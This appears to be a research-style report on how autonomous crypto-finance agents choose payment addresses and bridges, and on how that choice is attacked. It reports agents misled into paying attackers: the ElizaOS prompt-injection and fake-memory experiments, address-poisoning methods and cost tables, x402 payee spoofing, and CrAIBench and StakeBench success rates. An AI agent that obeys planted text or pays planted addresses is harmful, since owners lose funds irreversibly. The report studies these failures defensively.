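# How autonomous crypto-finance agents choose payment recipients, bridges and contract addresses, and how the choice can be checked

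## How an agent's decision becomes an irreversible transaction

Autonomous crypto-finance agents are programs that use a large language model to decide what to do with money on a blockchain, and then carry out the decision. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement without relying on a bank. An agent may trade, or manage a company's treasury and pay suppliers as their invoices come in. To send money, it has to fill in an address, and the money goes there even if the address is wrong.

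In *SoK*, a review of the security of these agents, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) set four conditions a program must meet to count as one. It must keep assets or payment credentials over time, plan and execute transactions independently, need no human approval for each transaction, and deal with outside systems such as exchanges and other agents. If a tool suggests a trade and waits for a person to confirm it, they call it a "co-pilot" instead. They also grade autonomy from level 0 to level 3. At level 0 the agent gives advice. At level 2 it acts within policy limits and people review its work from time to time. At level 3 people set broad goals and nobody reviews individual transactions. At levels 2 and 3, the agent can therefore send a transaction to a wrong address before anyone has seen it.

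### Addresses, contracts and tokens

An Ethereum address is "0x" followed by 40 hexadecimal digits. For an ordinary account, software derives the address from a public key, and whoever has the matching private key controls the account. The address contains no name. It also doesn't show whether it belongs to an ordinary account or a contract (a program stored on the blockchain), because both have addresses in the same format, according to Etherscan's *Understanding Ethereum Accounts*.

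Companies that pay suppliers on a blockchain often use a token such as USDC, which the company Circle issues and backs with dollars. The token's contract contains a table that records how many units each address owns. To pay someone in USDC, the payer sends a transaction to the USDC contract, which subtracts the amount from the payer's balance and adds it to the recipient's.

The details of that request are in the calldata, the part of a transaction that specifies the contract function to run and its arguments. The ethereum.org page *Transactions* decodes the calldata of a real token payment. The first four bytes select the function, here a plain transfer. The next 32 bytes contain the recipient's address, padded with zeros, and the last 32 contain the amount, 990,206,452 of the token's smallest units. The transaction also has a "to" field, but in a token payment it contains the address of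 the token contract, so checking only that field doesn't reveal who will receive the tokens.

Contracts sometimes need to take tokens out of a wallet themselves. The owner permits this by granting an allowance, which is a call to the token contract that names a spender and a maximum amount. The spender can then withdraw up to that amount without further approval. Granting an allowance is easy to treat as a formality because it moves no money, but a mistaken allowance can cost the owner any tokens it covers.

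Router and bridge contracts often receive allowances. A router carries out a swap or a series of calls for a user, and its calldata often includes a recipient. A bridge takes an asset on one blockchain and releases or creates its counterpart on another. Agents need bridges to move assets between networks that keep separate ledgers, such as Ethereum and Base (a second-layer network built on Ethereum). A destination is any address that receives funds, a spending permission or a contract call, which includes payees, token contracts, approved spenders, routers and bridges.

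### From a line of text to a signature

The agent's loop begins with context, meaning all the text the model works from. This includes the owner's instructions and other text that depends on the job. Zealynx, a security firm that audits blockchain software, describes trading bots that read Discord and Telegram feeds, market data and internal dashboards. In FinBot, a deliberately vulnerable invoice-handling application built for practice, Open Agent AI Security found that descriptions written by vendors go directly into the model's context. In x402, a payment protocol that Coinbase started, a web server can answer a request with a demand for payment and machine-readable payment instructions. As Mao and colleagues describe it, the payment details come from the party requesting the money.

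From this context, the model proposes a tool call, which is a structured request to an outside program, such as a request to pay a certain amount to a certain address on a certain chain. The address that appeared on a page is now an argument in the call, but the model still generates it as text, like the rest of its output.

Ordinary software then builds the transaction. For example, Trading Strategy's library function *prepare_deposit_for_burn* takes an amount, a destination chain and a recipient, and produces a bridge call. It also converts the chain's usual ID number into the bridge's own code for that chain. This is useful because models shouldn't encode bytes by hand. But those inputs can't show whether the recipient is really the supplier.

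Next a private key signs. Who has the key varies quite a lot:

- The agent's own process may have it. Mao and colleagues give the open-source framework OpenClaw as an example of a design in which the model directly controls private keys or has delegated authority to sign.
- A wallet provider may offer a choice. Circle sorts its wallets into developer-controlled ones, where the company running the software holds the keys, and user-controlled ones, where the end user does so through a PIN or a social login. It also offers smart-contract wallets that work with passkeys.
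- The key may be split or sealed. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 studies, systems and standards, includes threshold signing, where several parties must cooperate to produce a signature, and trusted execution environments, which are isolated modules inside a processor.

These arrangements determine who can refuse a transaction, but not whether anyone checks the recipient against anything before signing. If every party in a threshold scheme signs whatever the agent sends, the scheme protects the key from theft but won't stop a payment to the wrong recipient. Algithami calls signing authority a bearer asset because whoever has the key controls the funds, whereas the owner of an ordinary web service can issue a key with narrow permissions and revoke it later.

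Finally, computers on the network pass the transaction to one another and hold it in a pool of pending transactions. A validator, one of the participants that add blocks to the ledger, then includes it in a block and executes it.

### Why there is no chargeback

When a cardholder disputes a charge, the bank can reclaim the money from the merchant. On Ethereum, no one can reclaim a payment this way. The block containing the payment becomes "justified" and then "finalized", and after that, according to *Transactions*, only an attack on the network costing many billions of dollars could change it.

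A sender can try to cancel a transaction during the short time it is pending by submitting an empty payment to their own address with the same sequence number. This helps only if someone notices the mistake in time.

Afterwards, the sender has few options. Ethereum.org's *Frequently asked questions* suggests contacting the owner of the address, if the sender knows who that is, or the exchange's support team, if the address belongs to an exchange. Tokens sent to a contract may be recoverable if its author included a recovery function, which is rare. The issuer of USDC can intervene to some extent, because the token contract keeps a blacklist and, according to documentation on Mintlify, will not create new USDC for an address on it. The blacklist could stop a payment to a known thief but not one to an address that nobody had reported yet, and blocking an address does not pay the victim back.

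The owner may be unable to recover the loss from anyone else, such as the agent's developer. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, says that nobody is currently required to repay the owner when an agent executes a transaction badly. His example is a botched currency conversion, but the owner's position seems much the same when an agent pays a wrong address. He was reporting on a proposal for a financial protection framework by researchers from Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two smaller companies.

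### The fault: an identity that nobody validated

A mixed-trust context is one where the owner's instructions and material written by strangers stand side by side. Nearly any useful agent has one. Circle's developer documentation happens to be a harmless specimen. Above the technical matter Circle has placed a block of instructions for AI agents, asking them to install a plug-in package and to look up USDC addresses instead of hardcoding them. The advice about addresses is sensible enough. Still, an agent that follows it is taking instructions from a web page, and a forged page would reach the model by the same route. (When an attacker places such text so that the model treats it as an instruction, the attack is prompt injection.)

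Zealynx's *Unverified Financial Destination Selection* (2026) names and defines the resulting fault. An agent has the fault if it infers a destination's identity from a mix of trusted and untrusted content and nothing checks that identity against an independent source before the transaction is sent. In the sequence Zealynx describes, outside content influences the choice, the agent prepares an "otherwise valid transaction", and the review looks at the type of action instead of who receives the money. Zealynx rates the fault critical. Its entry is a category for auditors and doesn't count cases, so it doesn't show how common the fault is.

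An otherwise valid transaction still passes every check if a stranger's address replaces the supplier's, because none of the checks tests whose address it is. The software that builds the transaction puts the arguments in the right order and at the right length. The signature proves that the holder of the key authorised exactly these bytes. The network checks the signature and the sender's funds for the fee, and the token contract checks that there are enough tokens to move.

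*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes blockchains as one kind of trusted computer, a system that aims to guarantee that a correctly constructed program runs as instructed. That guarantee doesn't cover whether the instruction was a good one, so a blockchain that carries out a mistaken payment isn't defective. The paper also notes that an oracle, a component that brings outside data to such programs, can show that a weather report came from a particular website but not that it was raining. Similarly, a perfect record of which page or message an address came from doesn't prove that the address belongs to the payee.

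Comparing an address with a second source helps only if that source is independent, meaning that whoever supplied the address could not also have written the source. If an agent compares the address on an invoice with the one in the email it was attached to, a match is little evidence that the address is correct, because one person may have written both. Registries and allowlists, which are maintained records of verified or permitted addresses, are meant to provide an independent source.

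The fault can occur without an attacker. A model that miscopies a character, or uses an address the supplier abandoned last year, produces the same kind of well-formed transaction. An agent can have the fault and still pay everyone correctly for months because the text it reads has been accurate so far.

### An invoice for 40,000 USDC

Suppose a company's treasury agent manages USDC on Ethereum. A supplier sends an invoice for 40,000 USDC, payable on Base to an address given in the invoice. The owner has told the agent to pay approved invoices when they fall due.

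The most direct route is Circle's own bridge, the Cross-Chain Transfer Protocol (CCTP), which destroys USDC on one chain and creates it on another. Leaving fees aside, the payment goes like this:

1. The agent's software calls the USDC contract on Ethereum and grants an allowance to TokenMessengerV2, the bridge's entry contract. USDC has six decimal places, so the allowance is 40,000,000,000 units. This must come first, as Cyfrin, which runs courses for blockchain developers, and Arc, another network that uses the bridge, both explain.
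2. The software calls a function on TokenMessengerV2 with the name depositForBurn. In Circle's specification its arguments include the amount, the token to burn, the number of the destination chain (6 for Base) and the "mint recipient", which here should be the supplier's address on Base.
3. The contract burns the USDC and emits a message. Circle's attestation service, which runs outside the blockchain, signs that message.
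4. A contract on Base receives the signed message, and the bridge creates the USDC for the recipient named in it, as Circle's *CCTP Technical Guide* and the contract specification describe.

By the third step, the 40,000 USDC on Ethereum no longer exist, and the message already contains the recipient. The agent, or the software around it, has had to fill in several destinations by then.

| Destination | What belongs there | Who might supply it |
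|---|---|---|
| Token contract | Circle's USDC contract on Ethereum | Circle's published list, an address list made for agents, a search result, the model's training data |
| Approved spender | TokenMessengerV2 on Ethereum | Circle's documentation, a bridge company's API, a tutorial |
| Bridge | The same contract, on the direct route | Circle, another bridge company, payment instructions on the invoice |
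| Recipient on Base | An address that the supplier controls | The invoice, an email, the company's supplier records, the agent's stored memory |
| Router, if there is one | A contract that swaps another asset into USDC, or combines the swap with the bridging | A price-quoting service, a protocol's website, a social post, a tool's output |

The name "USDC" doesn't identify a single token contract. Circle's *USDC Contract Addresses* lists an Ethereum contract that begins with 0xA0b8 and a Base contract that begins with 0x8335, so an agent that reuses the Ethereum address on Base has the wrong one. Circle's *Experience the power of USDC on Base* warns that Base also has a bridged token, USDbC, which Circle did not issue. Agents can also get these addresses from third parties. For example, skills.sh has a list packaged as a "skill", which is reference material for an agent to load, with a note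 of when its maintainers last verified the entries. The list may well be accurate, but an agent that loads it is relying on those maintainers.

Several bridge contracts are legitimate, which makes a bad one harder to spot. Wormhole offers an integration contract that works with Circle's. Celer Network's *Circle Cross-chain USDC Transfer Protocol V2 (CCTP V2)* describes proxy contracts for the same purpose, and developers can fetch the related addresses from Celer's API. Circle also has a wrapper that collects fees up front. If the agent uses one of these, the approved spender may change along with the bridge, so an unfamiliar address in either row isn't proof of an error.

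Errors in two smaller arguments can also misdirect or stall the payment. If the agent enters 1 instead of 6 as the chain number, the payment goes to Avalanche instead of Base. The supplier's address will look normal there because compatible networks share one address format, as the payments company Banxa notes, but the supplier can reach the money only if they also control that address on Avalanche. The other argument, "destinationCaller", limits who may complete the transfer on the second chain, and a value of zero lets anyone do it. If the field contained a stranger's address, the USDC would leave Ethereum but not appear on Base until the stranger completed the transfer.

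Circle publishes its token and bridge addresses, so anyone can compare a proposed value with Circle's. For the recipient's row, only the supplier can say which address on Base is its own, and it usually does so on the invoice. Unless the company confirmed that address earlier through another channel, the agent has nothing to compare it with.

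## Where candidate addresses come from and who can plant them

The agent in the invoice example could also have taken the supplier's address from an old email, the list of past payments or a note it saved months ago. These sources differ in who can write to them and what it takes to plant an address there.

| Source | Who can write to it | Cost of planting an address | How the address appears to the agent |
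|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's message | The owner, or someone who has taken over the owner's account | Taking over the account, or getting the owner to forward something | An instruction from the person it works for |
| Invoices and email | Anyone who knows the inbox address | Almost nothing | Payment details in the usual place |
| Project documentation and search results | The site's maintainers, or anyone who can get a page into the results | A domain name and a few pages | A contract address under a familiar name |
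| Social posts | Any account holder | Nothing | An announcement or a reply |
| Token names and transaction memos | Anyone who creates a token or sends a transaction | A network fee | A token with a familiar name, or a note beside a payment |
| The wallet's transaction history | Anyone | A network fee and some computing time | A past payment to an address much like the supplier's |
| Stored memory | The agent, using text it has read, or anyone who can reach the store | Whatever it costs to get text in front of the agent | Something it already knows |
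| Quote services and other tools | The operator, an intruder, or the author of the data the tool passes on | Running or breaching a service, or writing to its data | A labelled field in structured data |
| Messages from other agents | The other agent's operator, or anyone who can influence that agent | Running an agent | Agreed payment terms |

An attacker can plant an address without including any instructions to the agent. For example, a forged invoice can look ordinary but list the attacker's address in place of the supplier's. When the owner asks the agent to pay the invoice, the agent pays the attacker. A filter that looks for prompt injection would find nothing odd, because the invoice contains no instructions to the model.

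### Messages, documents and search results

The owner's messages are the hardest place for a stranger to plant an address, because the stranger has to take over an account first. But if the owner pastes in an email and asks the agent to make the payment described in it, the address comes from whoever wrote the email, even though the instruction comes from the owner. Anyone can send an invoice to a company's accounts inbox or post on a social network. Posts on X triggered the Grok and Bankr transfers, described later among the incidents.

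A project's own documentation is usually a good source for a contract address if the agent finds the real site, but models can get the site wrong. Netcraft, a security company, asked a model where to log in to well-known services (*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*). The model gave 131 hostnames for 50 brands, and the brands didn't control 34% of them. Nearly 30% of the 131 were unregistered, parked or inactive, which left them open to takeover, and another 5% belonged to unrelated businesses.

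Most of the wrong answers weren't fraudulent sites at the time, though a criminal could have bought many of the names afterwards. SC Media's *Incorrect links output by LLMs could lead to phishing, researchers say* describes a worse case, in which the search tool Perplexity gave a phishing link as its first source when someone asked for the bank Wells Fargo's login page. SC Media also identifies the model in the main test as OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is now several generations old, so the 34% may not hold for current models. Netcraft also asked about login pages, not contract addresses. In the case closest to an agent's work, Thomson reports in The Register that scammers set up a fake interface to the Solana blockchain to tempt developers. He adds that phishers, who used to aim for high search rankings, now design sites to appear in AI-generated answers.

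### Token names and memos

A token's creator chooses its name and symbol, and nothing on Ethereum reserves "USDC" for Circle. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports 55,064 fake tokens imitating 100 popular ones, including 6,106 imitating USDC.

Some fake tokens imitate a real token's symbol with look-alike characters. *Address poisoning on Ethereum*, an analysis by Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, describes a fake of USDT, the dollar token issued by Tether. The fake's symbol has an accented U, a Cyrillic S and a Cyrillic T. Software that compares text exactly would reject it. The analysis also describes a fake that spells USDT correctly and differs only in its contract address. An agent that looks up a token by name can therefore choose a fake token's contract even if it reads every character correctly.

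Memos are notes that a sender attaches to a payment. Ethereum has no memo field for ordinary payments, but a sender can put text in the transaction's data. A tool that lists incoming payments with their notes can put a stranger's text next to the wallet's own records. The note might claim that a supplier has changed its address.

### Address poisoning

Wallet software often shortens addresses to their first and last few characters, and people who pay someone regularly tend to copy the address from their transaction history. Address poisoning exploits both habits. The attacker watches the blockchain for a payment, generates a look-alike of the recipient's address, and gets it into the payer's history. Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, describe three ways of doing so:

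- **Tiny transfer.** The attacker sends a very small amount of a real token from the look-alike address to the victim, often called dust. The history then shows an incoming payment from the look-alike.
- **Zero-value transfer.** Spenders draw on an allowance through a token function called transferFrom. Popular tokens let anyone call it without an allowance when the amount is zero. An attacker can therefore record a transfer of 0 USDC from the victim to the look-alike.
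- **Counterfeit token transfer.** The attacker creates a token whose contract reports transfers that nobody authorised. It can report that the victim sent the look-alike exactly the amount the victim has just paid the real recipient.

The last two methods make it appear that the victim has paid the look-alike address before. Dau and colleagues counted 37.7 million fake-token transfers on Ethereum between November 2022 and May 2025, and 99.7% of them appeared as payments from the target. An outgoing entry in a wallet's history is therefore poor evidence that its owner paid anyone, and an agent told to use the same address as last time could choose the look-alike.

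### What a look-alike costs

An attacker who wants an address with the right characters at each end also needs its private key, to be able to spend the money sent there. The attacker therefore generates random private keys and checks the address each one produces. Ethereum takes the address from a hash of the public key, so every hexadecimal character is effectively a random pick from 16. The chance that *k* chosen characters all match is (1/16)^*k*, so a match takes 16^*k* trials on average.

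For four characters at each end, *k* is 8, and 16^8 is 4,294,967,296, or about 4.3 billion. Tsuchiya and colleagues measured how fast ordinary hardware can run through the trials. One Nvidia RTX 8000 graphics card produced 516,437,000 addresses a second, and optimised code on a server's processor produced 460,665. Dividing the trials by those speeds gives the average time to imitate one particular address:

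| Characters matched | Average number of trials | One graphics card | One server processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (3 + 4) | 268 million | 0.5 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 8 (4 + 4) | 4.3 billion | 8 seconds | 2.6 hours |
| 10 (5 + 5) | 1.1 trillion | 35 minutes | 28 days |
| 12 (6 + 6) | 281 trillion | 6 days | 19 years |

Bitquery says a gaming graphics card takes 43 seconds to find an address that matches the first four and last four characters of another, which implies a slower card that tries about 100 million addresses a second. At either speed, the attacker can have the look-alike ready within a minute of the payment.

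Attackers can also save work by imitating many addresses at once. If a match with any of *r* targets will do, the average number of trials needed to match *k* characters falls to 16^*k*/*r*. Most of the large groups that Tsuchiya and colleagues compared reached at most 14 matching characters. With a million targets, matching 14 characters takes about 72 billion trials, or less than two days on one server processor, at an estimated cost of about $43. One group reached 20 characters, which Tsuchiya and colleagues estimate would have cost up to $1.7 million in rented graphics cards.

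Finding an address that matches all 40 characters would take about 10^48 trials, which is infeasible, so software that compares the complete address with a trusted copy will reject any look-alike. The attack works when someone compares only part of the address, or when the history is used as the trusted copy.

Planting the address is cheap too. Tsuchiya and colleagues estimate that one poisoning transfer costs about a dollar on Ethereum and a cent on Binance Smart Chain (BSC), which uses the same address format. According to Etherscan's *Address Poisoning Attacks Are Rising on Ethereum*, an upgrade in December 2025 has since lowered Ethereum's fees, and USDC transfers of less than a cent rose from 2.6 million in the 90 days before the upgrade to 14.9 million in the 90 days after. Some of those transfers were legitimate, but Etherscan thinks a large portion were likely poisoning attempts.

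### How often it works

Tsuchiya and colleagues (USENIX Security 2025) searched Ethereum and BSC transactions from July 2022 to June 2024. For each payment in a major stablecoin (a token meant to hold a steady value, usually one dollar), they checked the next 20 minutes for a transfer involving a look-alike of the recipient's address. A look-alike had to match at least the first three and last four characters. They counted a loss only if the victim received a poisoning transfer and then sent real tokens to the look-alike.

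Researchers found 270 million poisoning transfers aimed at 17 million addresses, and 6,633 payments to look-alike addresses worth at least $83.8 million. On Ethereum, only about one poisoning transfer in 10,000 led to a payment, but the larger groups still made money. One group took $29.0 million and spent $2.7 million on transaction costs.

The study also found 681 payments, worth $5.5 million, that seem to have been mistakes. In each case, the wrong address was too similar to the right one for an attacker to have generated it, and nobody ever moved the money. An agent could cause the same kind of loss by miscopying a character.

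Other totals differ, mostly because of what they include. Dau and colleagues put Ethereum losses at about $166 million between November 2022 and May 2025. That includes about $70 million from one mistaken payment in May 2024 of 1,155 WBTC, a token that tracks bitcoin. Tsuchiya and colleagues detected the attack but left out the loss because WBTC isn't a stablecoin. Bitquery's count for the year to July 2026 rose from $7.8 million to $22.3 million when it added payments in ether, and to $76.1 million when it accepted look-alikes that matched only three characters at one end. All of these figures are probably too low.

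The largest theft in the year Bitquery covered took 26 minutes. The victim had paid the same address fourteen times, always sending a test of 50 USDT before the full sum. On 19 December 2025 they sent the usual test. Three minutes later, a zero-value transfer to a look-alike address appeared in the victim's transaction history, and ten minutes after that the victim received half a cent of real USDT from the look-alike. The victim then sent 49,999,950 USDT to the look-alike. DL News reported that the victim had copied and pasted the scammer's address. It matched the first three and last four characters of the real one, and generating such a match takes about half a second on the graphics card in the table.

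In January 2026 another victim lost 4,556 ether, worth $12.4 million, to an attacker who had started planting false transfers eleven months earlier.

### What carries over from people to agents

The victims in these studies were people, and the studies attribute the losses to human habits, such as reading only the ends of an address and copying from a list. The studies didn't test agents, so we can't use the rate of one in 10,000 to estimate how often a model would choose a look-alike. A model may receive the whole address, but that helps only if the model or other software compares it with a reliable record.

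An agent that looks up recipients in its history reads the same false entries, and possibly more of them. Etherscan's website hides zero-value transfers by default, but a tool that reads transfer events directly from the network gets them all. A treasury wallet is also an attractive target. Tsuchiya and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.7 between how many stablecoin transfers a victim had made and how many attacks it received.

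Bitquery found a median of 4.5 days between the first false entry and the theft, so an agent that pays monthly invoices could easily have a look-alike address in its transaction history by the time the next invoice is due. An owner might tell the agent to send a small test payment first, but the test can give the attacker an address to copy, as it did in the December case. Bitquery advises taking the address for the main payment from wherever the payer first checked it, never from the record of the test.

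Cleaning up one wallet's history may not be enough either. Dau and colleagues describe a wallet that sent 28.99 ether to a look-alike address that had never targeted it. The attacker had planted the address in the history of another wallet that paid the same legitimate recipient. An agent that pools the histories of the wallets it manages could make the same mistake.

Attackers also plant addresses outside the transaction history. *Address poisoning the growing threat draining millions from crypto users*, by the blockchain security vendor Blockaid, describes a campaign against users of Safe, a smart-contract wallet. The attackers created about 15,000 look-alike wallets, which appeared in the victims' Safe interface.

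### Memory, tools and other agents

Stored memory can hide where an address came from. For example, an agent might read a forged email in March and save the supplier's "new" address. By June the email is no longer in its context, and the saved note looks like something the agent had confirmed itself. An attacker may also plant false records directly in memory, and the next section covers experiments on this.

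Many of an agent's tools connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Mao and colleagues describe as the main interface through which financial agents get market data and execute trades. A tool might return an address in a field labelled "recipient". The label doesn't show whether the tool's operator supplied the address or the tool copied it from a public page. A price-quoting service can go further and return a complete transaction with the destinations already in the calldata. Breaching such a service is much harder than sending an invoice, but a single breach could reach every agent that uses it. (Someone can also replace an address after the agent has chosen it, which is a separate problem for a later section.)

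Other agents can supply addresses too. In the Agent Commerce Protocol, made by the company Virtuals, agents negotiate terms and sign a proof of their agreement. The signature doesn't show that the other agent's operator is the supplier the owner had in mind. Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited figure of more than $3 million in payments between agents on Virtuals' platform without escrow or verification. Even an honest agent can pass on a bad address it picked up elsewhere.

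### When the seller's server names the payee

In x402, a payment protocol Coinbase released in May 2025, the server names the payee in a field called payTo. Suppose an agent requests a weather report that costs 0.01 USDC. The server replies with the HTTP status code "402 Payment Required" and a quote giving the amount, the token, the chain and the payTo address. The agent signs a payment on those terms and repeats its request with the payment attached. The server passes the payment to a facilitator, a service that checks it and submits it to the blockchain.

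Whoever controls the server controls the payTo address, and an encrypted connection confirms only which domain sent the quote. Trusting the quoted address may be acceptable for a one-cent purchase, since the agent might know the seller only by its web address and a spending limit would cap the loss, but it would be a bad way to choose the recipient of 40,000 USDC.

The published attacks mostly don't involve planting addresses. Four of the five in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) affect whether buyer and seller get what they are owed. In one live test, a single payment unlocked a service 248 times. In another attack, someone copies the signed payment on its way to the server and submits it first, so the buyer pays but receives nothing. The paper's formal proofs assume that sellers' servers follow the protocol, so they don't cover a server that names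 the wrong payee.

*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) tests x402 and its deployments against five requirements, including payment integrity and the single use of each authorisation. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) extends this kind of work to three more protocols. Such checks can find payments that don't match their quotes or that someone uses twice, but a payment can match its quote even when the quote came from the wrong seller.

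Li and colleagues' fifth attack shows how an agent could end up with that quote. Agents can find x402 sellers through Bazaar, a catalogue with more than 13,000 registered servers. The agent searches it and picks a seller from a shortlist, using details such as the name, description and price. Anyone who can register as a seller can write their own listing. In the experiments, agents chose a single server with a carefully written listing up to 71.8% of the time. When the catalogue was flooded with five listings under different names, agents chose one of the five up to 60.2% of the time. An agent that picks one of these servers then pays whatever address the attacker has put in payTo.

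## How models choose a destination, and how often they choose wrongly

When the treasury agent pays its 40,000 USDC invoice, it may have several addresses for the supplier. The company's records have one, the invoice gives another, and a note in the agent's memory lists a third as the supplier's new address. The model has to put one of them in the tool call.

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, describe this step formally. They write the agent's context at time *t* as

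*c*ₜ = (*p*ₜ, *d*ₜ, *k*, *h*ₜ)

Here *p* is the user's prompt, *d* is external data such as web pages and tool outputs, *k* is the agent's fixed knowledge, and *h* is its past interactions. Given this context, the model assigns a probability to each possible sequence of actions, and the agent takes the most probable one. The invoice is part of *d* and the saved note is part of *h*.

The formula keeps the four parts separate, but the model receives them joined as text. Developers can mark the parts with headings or tags, but a stranger can write text that looks like those markers. Nothing in the text proves which address the company authorised, so the model can only pick the one that seems most likely given the surrounding words. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about web-browsing agents, which cannot reliably treat the user's words as instructions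 and a page's words as data.

A model can get a wrong address in three ways. It may follow a planted instruction, such as a line on a web page telling agents to send payments elsewhere. It may rely on planted false information, such as the address on a forged invoice. Or it may make a mistake without an attacker, for example by miscopying a character. A model that refuses every suspicious instruction could still pay the forged invoice, so a good score on a test for one of these errors is weak evidence of how well the model avoids the others.

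### The attacks on ElizaOS

Patlan and colleagues at Princeton University and Sentient attacked ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social networks. At the time, bots built with it managed more than $25 million in total. ElizaOS keeps private keys in plug-ins, where the model can't access them. The model only chooses when to call a plug-in and with what arguments. This stops it from leaking a key, but it can still give a plug-in the wrong payment address.

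The researchers gave an agent an X account and a wallet on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network whose coins are worthless. They then replied to it on X, asking it to send 0.001 ether to an address they controlled, and it did. They repeated the test on Ethereum's main network, and the agent sent them real ether.

The researchers then tried to stop the attack by putting everything that came from X inside tags marking it as data, and telling the model not to follow harmful instructions found there. This worked, but the same kind of defence failed every time if the owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. ElizaOS had stored that transfer in its history, and the researchers think the model took the stranger's request to be consistent with it.

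This led the researchers to attack the history itself. ElizaOS keeps conversations from all its users and platforms in one database and feeds them into later contexts. On Discord, the researchers sent a message containing a fake conversation, formatted like ElizaOS's own records, that gave their address as the destination for transfers. The message ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message. When a user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent sent the funds to the researchers' address on the Sepolia test network. The user on X would have had no reason to look at Discord.

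In another experiment, the researchers wrote a false instruction into the database of an agent for the Cosmos network. When the user named a recipient, the agent replaced it with the attacker's address. So an agent may use the wrong address even when its owner supplies the correct one. An attacker must first get into the database, which is harder than posting a message, but many ElizaOS bots keep their memory in online storage that an intruder might reach.

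### How often the attacks worked

Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of simulated blockchain tasks, to measure the problem. It has 135 multi-step tasks with 564 attacks, and 31 single-step tasks with 121 attacks. The tasks cover transfers and bridging, trading, and votes in organisations that run on a blockchain. An attack counts as successful only if the agent does what the attacker wanted.

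The multi-step attacks took two forms. In one, the planted text appeared in a tool's output, wrapped in the most effective wording from an earlier benchmark. In the other, much the same text appeared in the agent's retrieved memory with a neutral introduction. The tests also used three system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to a model. The default prompt had no specific warning, the security prompt warned about risky instructions in memory and tool outputs, and the confirmation prompt required the model to get the user's explicit approval before any transaction. All three marked retrieved text as data.

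Pooling their results across the three kinds of task gives these success rates:

| Model | Tool output, default prompt | Tool output, security prompt | Tool output, confirmation prompt | Memory, default prompt | Memory, security prompt | Memory, confirmation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 58% | 18% | 93% | 92% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 29% | 5% | 95% | 77% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% | 13% | 78% | 64% | 46% |
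| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2% | 1% | 1% | 75% | 51% | 40% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest model in the test, resisted nearly all the text planted in tool outputs, but planted memories succeeded 55.1% of the time, averaged over the three prompts. A developer who had tested only the tool-output attack would have thought the model was safe.

Many of the attacks behind the 55.1% changed something other than the payment address, such as the token to buy or the way to vote, so the figure isn't the rate at which the model paid a wrong address. The benchmark also put the false memory entry in front of the model every time, so the figure doesn't account for the difficulty of planting one. The entries mixed instructions with claims (one said that a vote had been approved in advance), so the results don't show whether the model was obeying an instruction or believing a claim. All four models are now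 old, and nobody seems to have published comparable results for the models of 2026.

### Why asking for confirmation and retraining fell short

The confirmation prompt made the agents much less useful, although it looks like the best of the three in the table. With no attack, GPT-4o completed 122 of the 135 tasks under the default prompt and only 25 under the confirmation prompt. Claude Sonnet 3.7 went from 126 to 101. Some of the attacks probably failed only because the agent stopped before doing anything. In the voting tasks, GPT-4o mini followed planted memories slightly more often under the confirmation prompt (88.7%) than under the default prompt (84.7%).

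Asking the owner also helps only if the owner can tell that the address is wrong. d'Oleire Uquillas, in *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, Princeton's own account of the study, explains that the agent would ask for permission but keep the attacker's address as the default. An owner who sees the right supplier and the right amount could easily approve the payment.

Further training worked much better. Patlan and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on 2,199 blockchain requests with planted memories added and 3,000 ordinary requests. Of the 121 single-step attacks, 103 (85.1%) succeeded before the training and 2 (1.7%) after it. The share of users' tasks that the model completed while under attack rose from 44.6% to 85.1%.

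That is a large improvement, but it was measured only on simple, single-step tasks. Paying an invoice involves reading a document, looking up the supplier and preparing a transaction. The same team designed the training examples and the attacks, so an attacker with a different approach might succeed more often than 2 times in 121. d’Oleire Uquillas says it is unclear whether the fix would work in more complex situations.

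### Newer models and planted text

Newer models seem better at spotting crude tricks. In *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model both ignored a spoofed invoice with a poisoned address, but both proposed depositing into a fake bridge they had found in documentation. Each model attempted each task only once, so these results are anecdotal and can't provide a reliable error rate.

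The largest recent test, a benchmark called StakeBench that Wang and colleagues published in June 2026, puts agents in a simulated online shop and does not involve cryptocurrency. Attackers can write only where ordinary buyers and sellers can, in reviews, ratings and product details. The researchers tested two browsing agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each running on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 3,168 attacked runs included some, for comparison, in which the attack was in the user's own prompt. Attacks planted in the shop succeeded between 41.67% and 68.59% of the time, depending on the agent and model.

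Attacks worked best when they resembled what the user had asked for. In one experiment, a planted review tried to make the agent buy a particular product:

| Attacker's goal | BrowserUse | NanoBrowser |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a product in the category the user wanted | 70.83% | 79.17% |
| Buy a product in a different category | 30.56% | 27.78% |
| Do something other than buy | 5.56% | 27.78% |

This finding is worrying if it carries over to invoice payments, because an attacker who changes a supplier's address wants almost the same payment as the owner, with the same amount and supplier name but a different address. However, StakeBench doesn't include this case, and a shopping agent choosing between soft drinks has more freedom than one paying a named supplier.

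Attacks aimed at the user succeeded in about half the runs but noticeably disrupted the user's task in fewer than one in five. The owner of a treasury agent might likewise see a completed payment and no sign of an attack.

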